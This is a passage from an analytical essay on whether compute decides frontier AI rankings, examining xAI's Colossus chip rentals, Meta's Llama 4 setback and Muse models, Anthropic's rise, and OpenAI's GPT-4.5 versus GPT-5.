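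The contracts cover 435,000 chips. Data Centre Magazine's *Top 10* lists roughly 770,000 in the whole complex, so SpaceX rented out more than half. Colossus 1 has about 230,000 chips, which leaves about 95,000 of Anthropic's in Colossus 2. If those chips and Google's are of the types that Epoch AI lists for Colossus 2, each counts as about 2.5 H100e, and the two customers have nearly 800,000 H100e between them. By this rough conversion, xAI would have just under 600,000 of the 1,388,000 H100e at the two sites in June for itself and Cursor. That is about what it had at the end of 2025, a small amount for a lab whose rivals were multiplying their compute.

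The price suggests that the chips were worth more to the renters than to xAI. On the same conversion, Anthropic pays about $3.30 per H100e per hour and Google about $4.50. OpenAI's 2025 cloud spending, divided by its estimated average capacity, comes to about $2. Rental prices rose by around 30% in 2026, which explains only part of the difference. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) also says that Anthropic may be paying a large premium.

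xAI could not have earned as much by keeping the chips. Fortune (2026) reported that Grok had never filled Colossus 1, and quoted an estimate that Grok brought in less than $1 billion a year, against more than $40 billion for Anthropic. Anthropic's rent alone is about $15 billion a year. The price does not, however, prove that Anthropic's researchers get more out of a chip than xAI's do. Anthropic was short of capacity because it had planned for tenfold annual growth and was growing at a rate of 80-fold, so it was paying largely to serve its customers.

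A simpler explanation is that SpaceX needed the money. Its AI division lost $6.36 billion in 2025, up from $1.56 billion the year before, and AI took more than half of the company's $20.74 billion in capital spending. SpaceX signed both contracts within weeks of its listing, when analysts were pressing it to justify its valuation, and together they should bring in about $26 billion a year. Fortune points out that SpaceX also earns the margin of 30% or more that other labs pay to cloud companies. The terms suggest that SpaceX wants income now and its chips back later. According to the prospectus passage quoted in Willison (2026), either side can end the Anthropic agreements on 90 days' notice, and xAI was training Grok 5 at Colossus 2.

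The deal may also have had a technical motive. LeoDex's *SpaceX leases Colossus 1 data center to Anthropic after GPU latency issues* attributes it to slow connections between Colossus 1 and xAI's other sites and to differences in hardware. LeoDex is a weak source, but its account fits Epoch AI's inventory, which lists three types of chip in Colossus 1, two of them older than any in Colossus 2. Older chips that are hard to connect to the main cluster would be the obvious ones to rent out.

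That would explain why SpaceX rented out chips in Colossus 1, but not why it also rented out chips in Colossus 2 while Grok 5 was training there. The need for cash is a more convincing motive for the Colossus 2 rentals. The two explanations are compatible, though. The listing explains why SpaceX signed when it did, but if the company had expected its own models to earn more from the chips than the rent, it would have found the money elsewhere, since investors had been willing to fund the data centres.

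### Why xAI did not stay in front

Staff departures are the most common explanation for xAI's loss of the lead. They may have slowed the work, but they cannot account for both the fall and the later recovery. Grok 4 lost its lead in August 2025, when most of the twelve founders were still there. SemiAnalysis used the heading "Talent Exodus" in September 2025, and six founders had left by February 2026. Grok 4.5 and 4.6 then brought the lab back within reach of the leaders.

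xAI's late start explains even less about its models' performance. A lab held back by its age should start far behind and catch up gradually, but xAI reached the top within two years and then slipped. Starting late probably did leave it with fewer customers. OpenAI and Anthropic had years to build up users and revenue before xAI sold anything to businesses, and that revenue now pays for their chips.

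The case that xAI trained its models inefficiently is stronger. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) says Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size. It also gives a guess of 4 × 10^25 FLOP for the training of OpenAI's o1, which came out before Grok 3. If that is right, Grok 3 used at least two and a half times as much compute for at best a modest lead. LatestLY's *‘Claude Opus 4.5 Is Outstanding’* reports that Musk credited strong pretraining for the quality of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. That amounts to admitting that a rival was better at the stage where xAI had spent most heavily.

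Software work has also delayed xAI, and more chips would not have shortened the wait. In September Musk expected Grok 4.8, a model with 2.5 trillion parameters, to finish training within days. Eight weeks later he said it had entered reinforcement learning. EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026) reports that his reasons for the delay include replacing the lab's reinforcement-learning and inference software with new systems in C and C++ and revising the data for fine-tuning.

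But xAI's relative position in compute also worsened, even though Colossus kept growing. New Carlisle overtook Colossus 1 about two weeks before Grok 4 came out. During 2025 xAI's compute tripled while OpenAI's quadrupled. The rentals then kept xAI's own supply roughly flat in 2026, a year in which Epoch AI expected OpenAI and Anthropic to grow about fourfold again. Part of xAI's decline is therefore consistent with the view that compute decides the race. The situation in July and August 2026 is harder to explain on that view, because the lab with the least compute of the five was briefly close to the top.

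Chips got xAI to the frontier in about two years, which is good evidence that a newcomer with enough money can get there. xAI did not stay there, but it never had a lasting advantage in total compute, only the largest cluster for about ten months. Grok 5 will be a fairer test of whether a large amount of compute is enough. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists Colossus 2 as the second-largest AI data centre by power in November 2026, and xAI has been training Grok 5 there since at least May. If the model is well behind its competitors in early 2027, it will be hard to blame a shortage of chips, except to the extent that SpaceX chose to rent some out.

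## Meta: the Llama 4 setback and the models that followed

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, has one of the largest fleets of AI chips in the world, but it was well behind the frontier when it released Llama 4 in April 2025. This suggests that having a lot of compute isn't enough to put a lab at the frontier. How strong this evidence is depends on how many of the chips Meta's AI researchers could use, since the company also runs its social networks on them.

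### Scout, Maverick and Behemoth

Llama was Meta's family of open-weight models. In April 2025 the company released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, and previewed a much larger one called Behemoth. All three use a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only some of the model's parameters. *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* gives their sizes. The last column gives only a rough estimate of training compute, based on 6 FLOP per active parameter per token and an assumed 30 trillion tokens of training text for each model.

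| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Rough pretraining compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scout | 109 billion | 17 billion | 3 × 10^24 |
| Maverick | 400 billion | 17 billion | 3 × 10^24 |
| Behemoth | nearly 2 trillion | 288 billion | 5 × 10^25 |

On these assumptions, xAI's Grok 3, released two months earlier, used about 30 times as much compute as Maverick and twice as much as Behemoth. Scout and Maverick were cheap to run because they had so few active parameters. The Decoder reported prices as low as a tenth of those for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Meta immediately put Llama 4 into the assistant in its messaging apps, where running costs matter a great deal.

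In the launch text that Willison reproduces, Meta said Maverick beat GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on many benchmarks and matched DeepSeek's V3 on reasoning and coding. Independent testers found good results on standard tests but poor ones on long documents, although Meta had advertised that Scout could take in 10 million tokens at once. An early version of Behemoth trailed OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

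Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026) later gave Maverick 18 points and Scout 13, compared with 52 for the model Meta released a year after them. Meta never released Behemoth, and Epoch AI mentions reports that the company discussed abandoning it in favour of a closed model.

### The LMArena dispute

Maverick did look like a frontier model on one ranking, LMArena's Chatbot Arena, which is based on users' votes. Meta's launch text reported a score of 1417 but attributed it to an "experimental chat version", which was not the model people could download. Testers soon noticed that the downloadable model behaved differently.

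In a statement on 8 April 2025, quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made clear that it had customised the model to please human voters. LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the votes and changed its rules. It then tested the released version. According to TechEDT's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*, that version ranked below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all older models. A user's post quoted in the article put it in 32nd place.

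Meta had a partial defence. As heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out, LMArena did not forbid customised versions, and the submitted model's name included "Experimental". Meta said it tried many variants. But nothing on the leaderboard showed that the score belonged to a model readers could not get. Critics also alleged that benchmark answers had leaked into Llama 4's training data, which would have inflated other scores. Meta denied this.

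The episode shows that a lab can gain many places on Chatbot Arena by training a model to write in a style voters like. Grok 3's first place there two months earlier is therefore weaker evidence than it seemed at the time that xAI's chips had brought it to the frontier, though nobody has shown that xAI trained Grok 3 this way.

### How many chips Meta's researchers had

Epoch AI estimates that Meta used roughly half of its running chips at the end of 2025 to select posts and advertisements for its social networks. Its AI lab still had about a million H100e. The end-of-2024 figure is more relevant to Llama 4, which was released about three months later. Epoch AI estimates that the lab had 248,000 H100e at that point. Google DeepMind and OpenAI had more, but Anthropic and xAI had slightly less, and both made better models than Maverick.

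The estimate could be too high, because nobody outside Meta knows how the company divided its fleet. Suppose the lab had only half as many chips, 124,000 H100e. Anthropic would then have had 1.7 times as much compute. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, that ratio is worth

t = ln 1.7 / ln 12 = 0.21 years

or between two and three months. Maverick was behind a model that Anthropic had released in 2024, so even this pessimistic guess does not explain the gap.

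Meta's fleet was also large enough for the Llama 4 models, and the lab made a poor model despite having ample compute. At a sixth of the chips' specified speed, 248,000 H100e would need about a week for a run roughly the size of Behemoth's and about ten hours for one the size of Maverick's. No lab can give all its chips to one run, but Meta clearly had enough to train a much larger model than Maverick.

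### What went wrong

The best-documented cause of the setback is Meta's training recipe. Meta says in *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) that it spent nine months rebuilding its pretraining, changing the model architecture, optimisation and data selection. Its researchers trained a series of small models, fitted a scaling law to them and found that the new recipe needed less than a tenth of the compute that Maverick's did to reach the same performance.

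If the field's algorithmic efficiency triples annually, a lab that kept pace would have gained a factor of three in a year. Meta's tenfold gain was about 3.3 times that, equivalent to roughly one more year of ordinary progress. This suggests that Llama 4's recipe was about a year out of date.

The tenfold gain is probably an overestimate. Meta had an interest in making its old model look wasteful, and extrapolating from small models to large ones is risky. Maverick also has few active parameters, which makes it cheaper to serve but means it needs more training to reach a given level. Some of the gain may therefore reflect a different choice about running costs.

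Meta was also late to reasoning training, the form of reinforcement learning that teaches a model to work through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 were both out when Llama 4 launched. Engadget's *Meta introduces Llama 4 with two new AI models available now* reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, promised a fourth model called Llama 4 Reasoning, but it never appeared. Artificial Analysis scored Maverick and Scout as non-reasoning models, and their lack of reasoning training explains part of the gap between them and the leading models. The difference between OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which have about the same pretraining loss, shows how much reasoning training can add. Making up for its absence with more pretraining compute would have been very expensive.

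It is harder to say how much Meta's organisation was to blame. Zuckerberg evidently thought it was, since he gave the work to a new lab under an outsider, but that is only indirect evidence. Departures and weak management could have led to the poor recipe and the late start on reasoning, or Meta's researchers could have bet on the wrong methods, as good researchers sometimes do.

### The hiring campaign

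In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data for AI labs, and hired its co-founder Alexandr Wang as chief AI officer. *Life After Llama* also describes offers to individual researchers worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The recruits joined a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs.

Meta's Scale AI deal cost $14.3 billion, more than Colossus 1, which Epoch AI prices at $12.9 billion for 276,000 H100e. At the same price per H100e, the money would have bought about 306,000, more than Meta's whole lab had at the end of 2024. Meta got a stake in Scale and hired Wang, but a company that thought its main problem was a shortage of chips would hardly have spent the money this way.

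Zuckerberg also relied on a second unit working alongside Wang's lab. According to an internal memo, the unit's job was to build "the data engine that helps our models get better, faster" (Fortune, 2026). Many observers saw the second unit as a hedge in case the longer-term research at Wang's lab did not produce useful products.

Epoch AI argues that labs with little compute cannot expect to have better ideas than the rich ones, partly because rich labs can offer higher salaries and hire away their best researchers. Meta's hiring campaign is an extreme case. On this view, talent and compute tend to end up in the same labs because the same money buys both. But Epoch AI also noted in the essay, published on 7 April 2026, that the results of Meta's hiring had yet to be seen. Meta released its first new model the next day.

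### The Muse models

That model, Muse Spark, ranked fourth on the Artificial Analysis index, behind models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. It used 58 million output tokens to complete the tests, compared with 157 million for Claude Opus 4.6. It was weaker at agentic work, scoring 1427 on a test of realistic office tasks, against 1648 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 1676 for GPT-5.4. It was also the first major Meta model whose weights the company did not release.

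Three updates followed by September, each closer to the top than the one before.

| Month (2026) | Meta's model | Score | Highest score at the time | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | Muse Spark 1.1 | 51 | Claude Fable 5, 60 | 9 |
| August | Muse Spark 1.2 | 54 | Claude Opus 5, 61 | 7 |
| September | Muse Spark 1.3 (preview) | 62 | Claude Fable 5.1, 66 | 4 |
| November | Muse Wonder | 44 | Claude Fable 5.2, 65 | 21 |

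The July figure comes from Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026), which also lowers the April model's score from 52 to 43 because the index had changed since April. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026) puts Meta in a tie with SpaceXAI for third among American labs. By September, only Anthropic's models were ahead of Meta's, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026). The score of 62 belongs to a version that Meta offered only to partners. The public version scored 61, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and cost less per task than any other model scoring 59 or more.

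Then the index changed again, and most of Meta's apparent gains disappeared. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* page now gives the model 37 points, down from 62. Grok 4.6 also fell, from 61 to 31. The November gap of 21 points is not directly comparable with September's gap of 4, because the newer tests are harder and spread the models further apart. The leaders had also released better models in the meantime.

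Muse Wonder, released on 12 October, scored 44 points on the index, a solid improvement of 7 points in six weeks over Muse Spark 1.3. On the same version of the index, Claude Opus 5.5 had 58 that month, and even Moonshot, with far less compute than Meta, had 46.

Muse Wonder's score of 44 may understate Meta's best work. Meta launched it together with a more capable version, Muse Wonder Full, for subscribers to its coding product. Artificial Analysis tested Muse Wonder at its "max" effort setting, not Muse Wonder Full. Muse Wonder Full would have to score 21 points higher than Muse Wonder to match Claude Fable 5.2. That is a bigger gain than the difference between Muse Wonder and Scout's successor generation would suggest for a larger version of the same model.

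Meta's own research suggests why the Muse Spark models did worse on new tests. *Muse Wonder* (Meta, 2026) compares scores on the kinds of task Meta had targeted in post-training with scores on kinds it had not. At the same score on the targeted tasks, Muse Wonder Full did better than Muse Spark 1.3 on the others. Meta attributes this to a larger and stronger base model. If that is right, post-training can bring a smaller model level with the leaders on established benchmarks, but the benefit shrinks when the tests change. The comparison covers only two models and Meta chose the tasks, so it is suggestive at most.

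The small model Muse Ember, which Meta had released by 9 November, fits the same explanation. Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) found that it cost $0.14 per task, about a fiftieth of Muse Wonder's $6.95, yet scored only 8 points lower. It matched Muse Wonder on a test of office automation. Its main weakness was factual knowledge. It answered only 21% of a set of knowledge questions correctly, mostly because it declined to answer 64%.

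### What talent added, and how long it took

Meta says its overhaul began in the summer of 2025. It released Muse Spark about nine months later, a year after Llama 4, and matched OpenAI on the index then in use only in September 2026. A lab with less money would probably need longer, since Meta could replace its researchers, rebuild its software and expand its computing capacity at the same time.

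Meta's new staff arrived while its compute was growing, so nobody can say exactly what they contributed. The lab's compute grew about fourfold during 2025, from 248,000 to 996,000 H100e. If Meta's tenfold efficiency gain is accurate and the lab put the extra chips into training in proportion, its effective compute grew 40-fold, and better methods supplied about 60% of that growth on a logarithmic scale. But developing those methods took many experimental runs, and the same team with a tenth of the chips would have tested far fewer ideas.

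Hiring also did not bring Meta to the very top. Meta trained Muse Wonder at Prometheus, a data centre it describes as gigawatt-scale. At the 865 H100e per megawatt that Epoch AI uses for Anthropic, a full gigawatt is about 865,000 H100e, although the whole site may not have been running during training. Anthropic had about 1.2 times as much compute as Meta's lab at the end of 2025. By the same formula as before, that advantage is worth less than a month of progress, far too little to explain a gap of 21 points.

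## Anthropic: a leading lab that began with less compute than OpenAI and Google

Anthropic was founded in 2021 by former OpenAI employees and sells its models under the name Claude. At the end of 2024 it had roughly half as much compute as OpenAI or Google DeepMind, but in November 2026 its Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first on the Artificial Analysis index. Meta trailed Anthropic despite spending heavily on hiring and having about the same amount of compute. Anthropic is therefore the hardest case to reconcile with the claim that compute determines the ranking of well-supplied labs.

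### Rank and compute in 2025 and 2026

The scores come from several versions of the Artificial Analysis index, so only the ranks can be compared across rows. The last column shows Anthropic's compute spending as a share of OpenAI's.

| Date | Anthropic's best model | Score | Highest score | Anthropic's rank | Spending share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 64 | 73 (xAI) | Below xAI, OpenAI and Google | 42% (all of 2025) |
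| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 70 | 73 (Google) | Joint 2nd, with OpenAI | 42% (all of 2025) |
| Early April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 53 | 57 (Google and OpenAI) | 3rd | About 58% (second quarter) |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 60 | 60 | 1st | About 73% (third quarter) |
| August 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 61 | 1st, or level with OpenAI | About 73% (third quarter) |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 | 66 | 1st | About 73% (third quarter) |
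| October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | 58 | 1st | – |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 | 65 | 1st | – |

The 2025 share comes from the two companies' reported cloud bills, and the 2026 shares are rough calculations. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, and reportedly about $6 billion in the second. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion over the year, three times its 2025 total. If its spending rose steadily at that rate, it spent about $10.4 billion in the second quarter and $13.7 billion in the third.

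The gap was narrower when measured in chips. Anthropic had 54% as many H100 equivalents as OpenAI at the end of 2024 and 68% as many at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's median estimates. By either measure, Anthropic clearly had less compute than OpenAI when it took first place.

Anthropic's lead over OpenAI was only one point in October, though, and effort settings alone can make a far larger difference. Its 8-point lead over Google DeepMind that month is harder to dismiss, and DeepMind also had more compute than Anthropic at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's median estimate.

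### What Anthropic spent on training

Training costs are a better test than total compute. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025, according to reporting by The Information, and Epoch AI treats that figure as R&D compute. Inference cost another $2.7 billion. OpenAI spent about half of its $16.3 billion cloud bill on R&D, or roughly $8.2 billion, twice what Anthropic spent on training.

These numbers are second-hand. The Anthropic total comes from projections made near the end of the year, and Epoch AI estimated the inference cost from a reported gross margin of 40%. OpenAI's audited accounts partly support the figure for its bill. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* relays a report that close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs went to Microsoft, its largest compute supplier. Even if these numbers are imprecise, OpenAI spent more on R&D than Anthropic did. To match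 Anthropic's lower spending, it would have had to use only a quarter of its compute for R&D.

In chips, the R&D gap was again smaller. Anthropic's split implies that about 60% of its compute went to R&D, or about 720,000 of its 1.19 million H100e at the end of 2025, compared with about 870,000 for OpenAI. So OpenAI had somewhere between 1.2 and 2 times as much R&D compute as Anthropic. This was a real but modest disadvantage for Anthropic, equivalent to a lag of between one month and a little over three months by the same formula as before.

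The AI Corner's *Anthropic Just Passed OpenAI in Revenue. Spending 4x Less* (2026) presents a much larger, fourfold gap in training costs as if it described current spending. SaaStr's *Anthropic just passed OpenAI in revenue while spending 4x less* (2026) traces the figure to confidential financial documents that the Wall Street Journal published. In those documents, OpenAI projected $121 billion of compute spending in 2028, while Anthropic's projected training costs peaked at around $30 billion in the same period.

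The fourfold gap is therefore a forecast for 2028. It may also compare different things, since SaaStr describes OpenAI's figure as compute and Anthropic's as training. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was already spending close to $40 billion a year on compute and infrastructure, including inference.

### Coding, consumers, research and staff

The usual explanation for Anthropic's rise is its focus on businesses, and on programmers in particular. Claude Code, a tool that writes and edits software, launched publicly in May 2025 and was bringing in $2.5 billion a year by February 2026. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) credits the company's lead largely to its early focus on enterprise customers.

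This focus explains Anthropic's revenue better than it explains its models' performance. Annualised revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, yet in early April Anthropic was third on the Artificial Analysis index. The focus could still have improved the models by supplying the kind of data SpaceX acquired when it bought Cursor. It also helps Anthropic in the rankings, because coding and knowledge work make up half of the current index. In May 2026 Epoch AI judged Google DeepMind to be behind Anthropic and OpenAI in agentic coding, so specialisation may account for part of Anthropic's lead over Google. It is a weaker explanation for the lead over OpenAI, whose coding tool, Codex, had two million weekly users by April.

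Another explanation is that Anthropic uses less compute on people who pay nothing. It has roughly 5% as many consumer users as ChatGPT, according to SaaStr. But the saving is hard to find in the 2025 accounts. Anthropic spent about 60 cents on inference for each dollar of revenue, and OpenAI spent about 62 cents. The OpenAI figure is based on half of its cloud bill going to inference and revenue of $13.07 billion. The comparison is rough, and Anthropic's revenue looks larger because it books the full price of sales through cloud companies, while OpenAI books only its share.

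The effect on research was small too. If Anthropic had split its compute evenly, as OpenAI did, it would have had $3.4 billion for R&D instead of $4.1 billion. That difference amounts to less than a month of progress.

Better research methods are a more promising explanation, but nobody has measured them directly. In 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's CFO reveals the compute gamble that could sink any AI company* (2026), chief financial officer Krishna Rao calls Anthropic "the most efficient users of compute amongst any of the frontier labs", though he has an obvious interest in that view. PitchBook's *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's mix of chip suppliers makes inference three to four times cheaper at scale. An advantage that large should have shown up in Anthropic's 2025 inference costs per dollar of revenue. It did not, although the company may have been too small then to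 benefit fully.

Anthropic uses its chips carefully in at least one way. It schedules training outside peak hours, on chips that serve customers at busy times, according to a source quoted in Axios' *AI's compute wars*.

If Anthropic matched OpenAI with half the R&D compute, its methods were about twice as efficient. The field as a whole, improving threefold a year, takes seven or eight months to gain that much. If the compute gap was only 1.2 times, as the chip-based estimate suggests, the lead would be about two months. Both figures include the effects of better data, luck with release dates and the index's weighting toward coding, as well as better research.

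Staff retention could help a lab develop better methods, because researchers who stay remember which experiments failed. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, reported in 2025 that Anthropic had kept 80% of its hires after two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Meta's low retention fits its troubles, but the other labs' results don't follow the same pattern. DeepMind kept almost as many people as Anthropic and fell behind it, while OpenAI lost far more and stayed within a point of the lead. High retention may also be partly a result of Anthropic's success, since people tend to stay at a company whose value is rising.

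### The capacity shortage of 2026

A lab has to order capacity before it knows how many customers it will have. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said there was "no hedge on earth" against buying too much, which could bankrupt the company. In February 2026 he said that Anthropic was spending "somewhat less" than some of its rivals (quoted in Kim, *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*).

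Demand then grew much faster than Anthropic had planned for. Annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion in April, and the company ran short of servers. Paying customers hit usage limits and outages. When Anthropic capped use at peak hours, OpenAI said it would double its own limits. Some business customers left for competitors because of the downtime, according to Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* (2026). Anthropic also made its smaller Sonnet model the default, according to an interviewee in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*.

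Quartz (2026) reported that in April OpenAI told investors its infrastructure gave it a structural lead over a compute-constrained Anthropic. Kim agreed that Anthropic would probably suffer for having underestimated demand.

Anthropic bought $5 billion of computing capacity under short-term agreements in the third quarter, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). This capacity was considerably more expensive than capacity under long-term contracts, and it was the main reason Anthropic gave for an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports the loss and profit, along with a fall in quarterly revenue growth from 144% to 47%. It is unclear whether the compute shortage caused the slowdown. Anthropic also lost about $600 million to price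 cuts and discounts between the two quarters, and *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) describes the cause of the slower growth as the biggest open question about the company's finances.

Anthropic's models took the lead on the index in July and kept it despite the compute shortage. Either Anthropic protected its research from the shortage, or the effects of lost experiments have yet to reach a released model. The shortage arose because Anthropic had not ordered enough capacity early enough, not because it lacked money. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it.

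Anthropic has since been catching up with OpenAI. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's compute spending was $433 million in 2023 and is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI. In May, Epoch AI cited outside forecasts that each company would have 5 to 6 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2026.

Spending suggests that Anthropic had not quite caught up with OpenAI by the autumn. If Anthropic spent 73% as much as OpenAI in the third quarter and each company's spending keeps growing at its current rate, Anthropic will draw level in about 13 months, in the autumn of 2027. Spending is an imperfect measure of compute here, because Anthropic paid short-term prices and got fewer chips for each dollar than it would have under long contracts.

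Anthropic was never compute-poor, even at the end of 2024, so its success is not evidence that a lab can reach the frontier without a lot of compute.

### Whether skill replaced compute or paid for it

Anthropic may have risen because its researchers made up for a shortage of chips with better methods. Alternatively, it may have made models that customers wanted, then used the revenue to buy the chips that kept it in front. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) calls this second process the compute feedback loop.

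Part of the loop between model quality, revenue and compute is well documented. You and Bye link Anthropic's surge in revenue to coding agents becoming good enough around the time of Claude Opus 4.5, in late 2025. Customers were willing to pay for quality, and Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at PitchBook, argues in Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026) that a more expensive Claude model can cost less per finished task because it gets the answer right more often. Compute spending rose afterward, to $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), and to more than that in the third quarter alone.

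The loop between revenue and compute cannot explain Opus 4.5, because the model came out before the 2026 surge in revenue that could have paid for more chips. In 2025, Anthropic spent about half as much as OpenAI on R&D compute. Its methods made up for the difference in this case, but the gap was at most a factor of two.

Fable 5, which took first place in July, is a less clear case. Anthropic signed its large new contracts with Amazon and Google in April, but they add capacity over several years. In May it rented Colossus 1, whose chips were already running, but it urgently needed capacity to serve customers. Most of the compute behind Fable 5 was therefore probably in place or on order before the revenue surge. By the time Fable 5.2 appeared in November, Anthropic had been spending at several times its 2025 rate for months, so outsiders can no longer separate the effect of its skill from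 the effect of the chips it paid for with the revenue that skill brought in.

A lab with a strong model can also secure compute before it has earned the money to pay for it. In November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, Anthropic announced a $50 billion investment in computing infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan, much of it arranged in early 2026 before revenue took off. The lenders were relying on Anthropic's future payments, and Google and Broadcom, which profit from the chips, agreed to cover part of the losses if those payments stopped.

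Anthropic's contracts suggest that its managers do not expect skill to make up for having less compute for long. The company has committed to about $895.4 billion in spending, most of it on compute and infrastructure, and $69.8 billion of that is due by the end of September 2027. Much of the capacity will serve customers and replace expensive short-term rentals, so the total overstates what Anthropic thinks its research needs. Even so, Anthropic would have little reason to commit to so many chips if it expected to stay ahead with half as many as its rivals.

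## OpenAI: GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and gains from better training methods

It is hard to isolate the effect of compute by comparing labs, because they also differ in staff, data, customers and luck. Two models from the same lab differ in fewer ways. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August 2025. GPT-5 was the better model, although OpenAI very likely used less compute for its final training run than for GPT-4.5's.

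### A bigger model and a better one

With GPT-4.5, OpenAI tried to improve its models mainly by enlarging pretraining. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* puts the model's pretraining compute at ten times GPT-4's. OpenAI had no single cluster big enough for the run. *GPT 4.5*, a page of technical notes, quotes the company's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying the team had to train across several at once. The notes list prices of $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, 15 and 10 times those of GPT-4o.

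GPT-4.5 was weak at coding for its size. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says he believes OpenAI found it worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet and saw this as "a big disaster".

Pretraining had not stopped working, though. In 2024 Meta released eight text-only Llama 3 models, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, within eight months. Its methods cannot have changed much in that time, so differences between the models mostly reflect compute. *Pre-training isn't dead* uses these models to estimate how performance improves with compute, applies that trend to the step from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and concludes that GPT-4.5 did as well as predicted or slightly better. This assumes that OpenAI's models gain from compute at the same rate as Meta's, which outsiders cannot check.

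OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 94.6% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs. It replaced GPT-4.5 and four other models in ChatGPT. Each earlier generation of GPT had been roughly 100 times larger than the last, and *Transformer* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP of pretraining to continue that pattern.

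However, GPT-5 was only a modest improvement on OpenAI's previous best model, o3, from April 2025. Epoch AI scores o3 at 147 and GPT-5 at 150 on its Epoch Capabilities Index. The earlier gain from GPT-4o to o3, about 22 points by the scores Lorica cites, came mostly from reasoning training, which OpenAI introduced with o1 in September 2024.

### How firm the compute estimate is

Epoch AI judges that GPT-4.5 "very likely" used more compute than GPT-5, but its comparison gives no FLOP figure for either model. It illustrates the saving with a hypothetical in which GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. With the new reasoning methods, a model pretrained for $20 million could reach the same overall performance with the same $2 million of post-training. The total cost would fall from $202 million to $22 million, a factor of about nine.

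The dollar amounts are rough. In a note to the same article, Epoch AI guesses that GPT-4.5 really cost slightly less than the $500 million or so that xAI spent on Grok 4. The tenfold reduction in pretraining is also rough, because the data are limited and the figure varies between benchmarks. Ordinary progress explains a small part of the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. If algorithmic efficiency triples in a year, it improves by a factor of 1.7 in the six months between their releases.

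It is also unclear which compute to count. A lab can use a large model to write training data for a smaller one, and some of the large model's compute arguably counts toward the smaller model's total. OpenAI has not said whether it used GPT-4.5 to train GPT-5 this way. If it did, GPT-5 took more compute than its own training run suggests.

The estimate covers only the final training runs, and OpenAI's total R&D compute grew. Epoch AI estimates, from projections reported by The Information, that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025. The 2024 figure includes $3 billion for training models and $2 billion for buying research chips. Epoch AI inferred the chip purchase from a reported $1 billion of amortisation, which it assumed was half the price. If OpenAI was spreading the cost over four years, the purchase was $4 billion and the 2024 total was $7 billion,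 still less than in 2025.

Even at $500 million, GPT-4.5's final run would have been a tenth of the $5 billion. Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. GPT-5's cheap final run therefore depended on a very expensive search for its training methods. A lab that could afford that run but not the experiments could not have made GPT-5 by itself.

Ranking labs by their largest training run would have been misleading in the two and a half years after GPT-4. The compute used in the largest runs grew about fivefold a year, or roughly 56-fold in total, but most of the best models, including o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used less than three times as much compute as GPT-4.

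### Why reinforcement learning paid better, and why that could not last

Until 2024, labs used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training on most language models.

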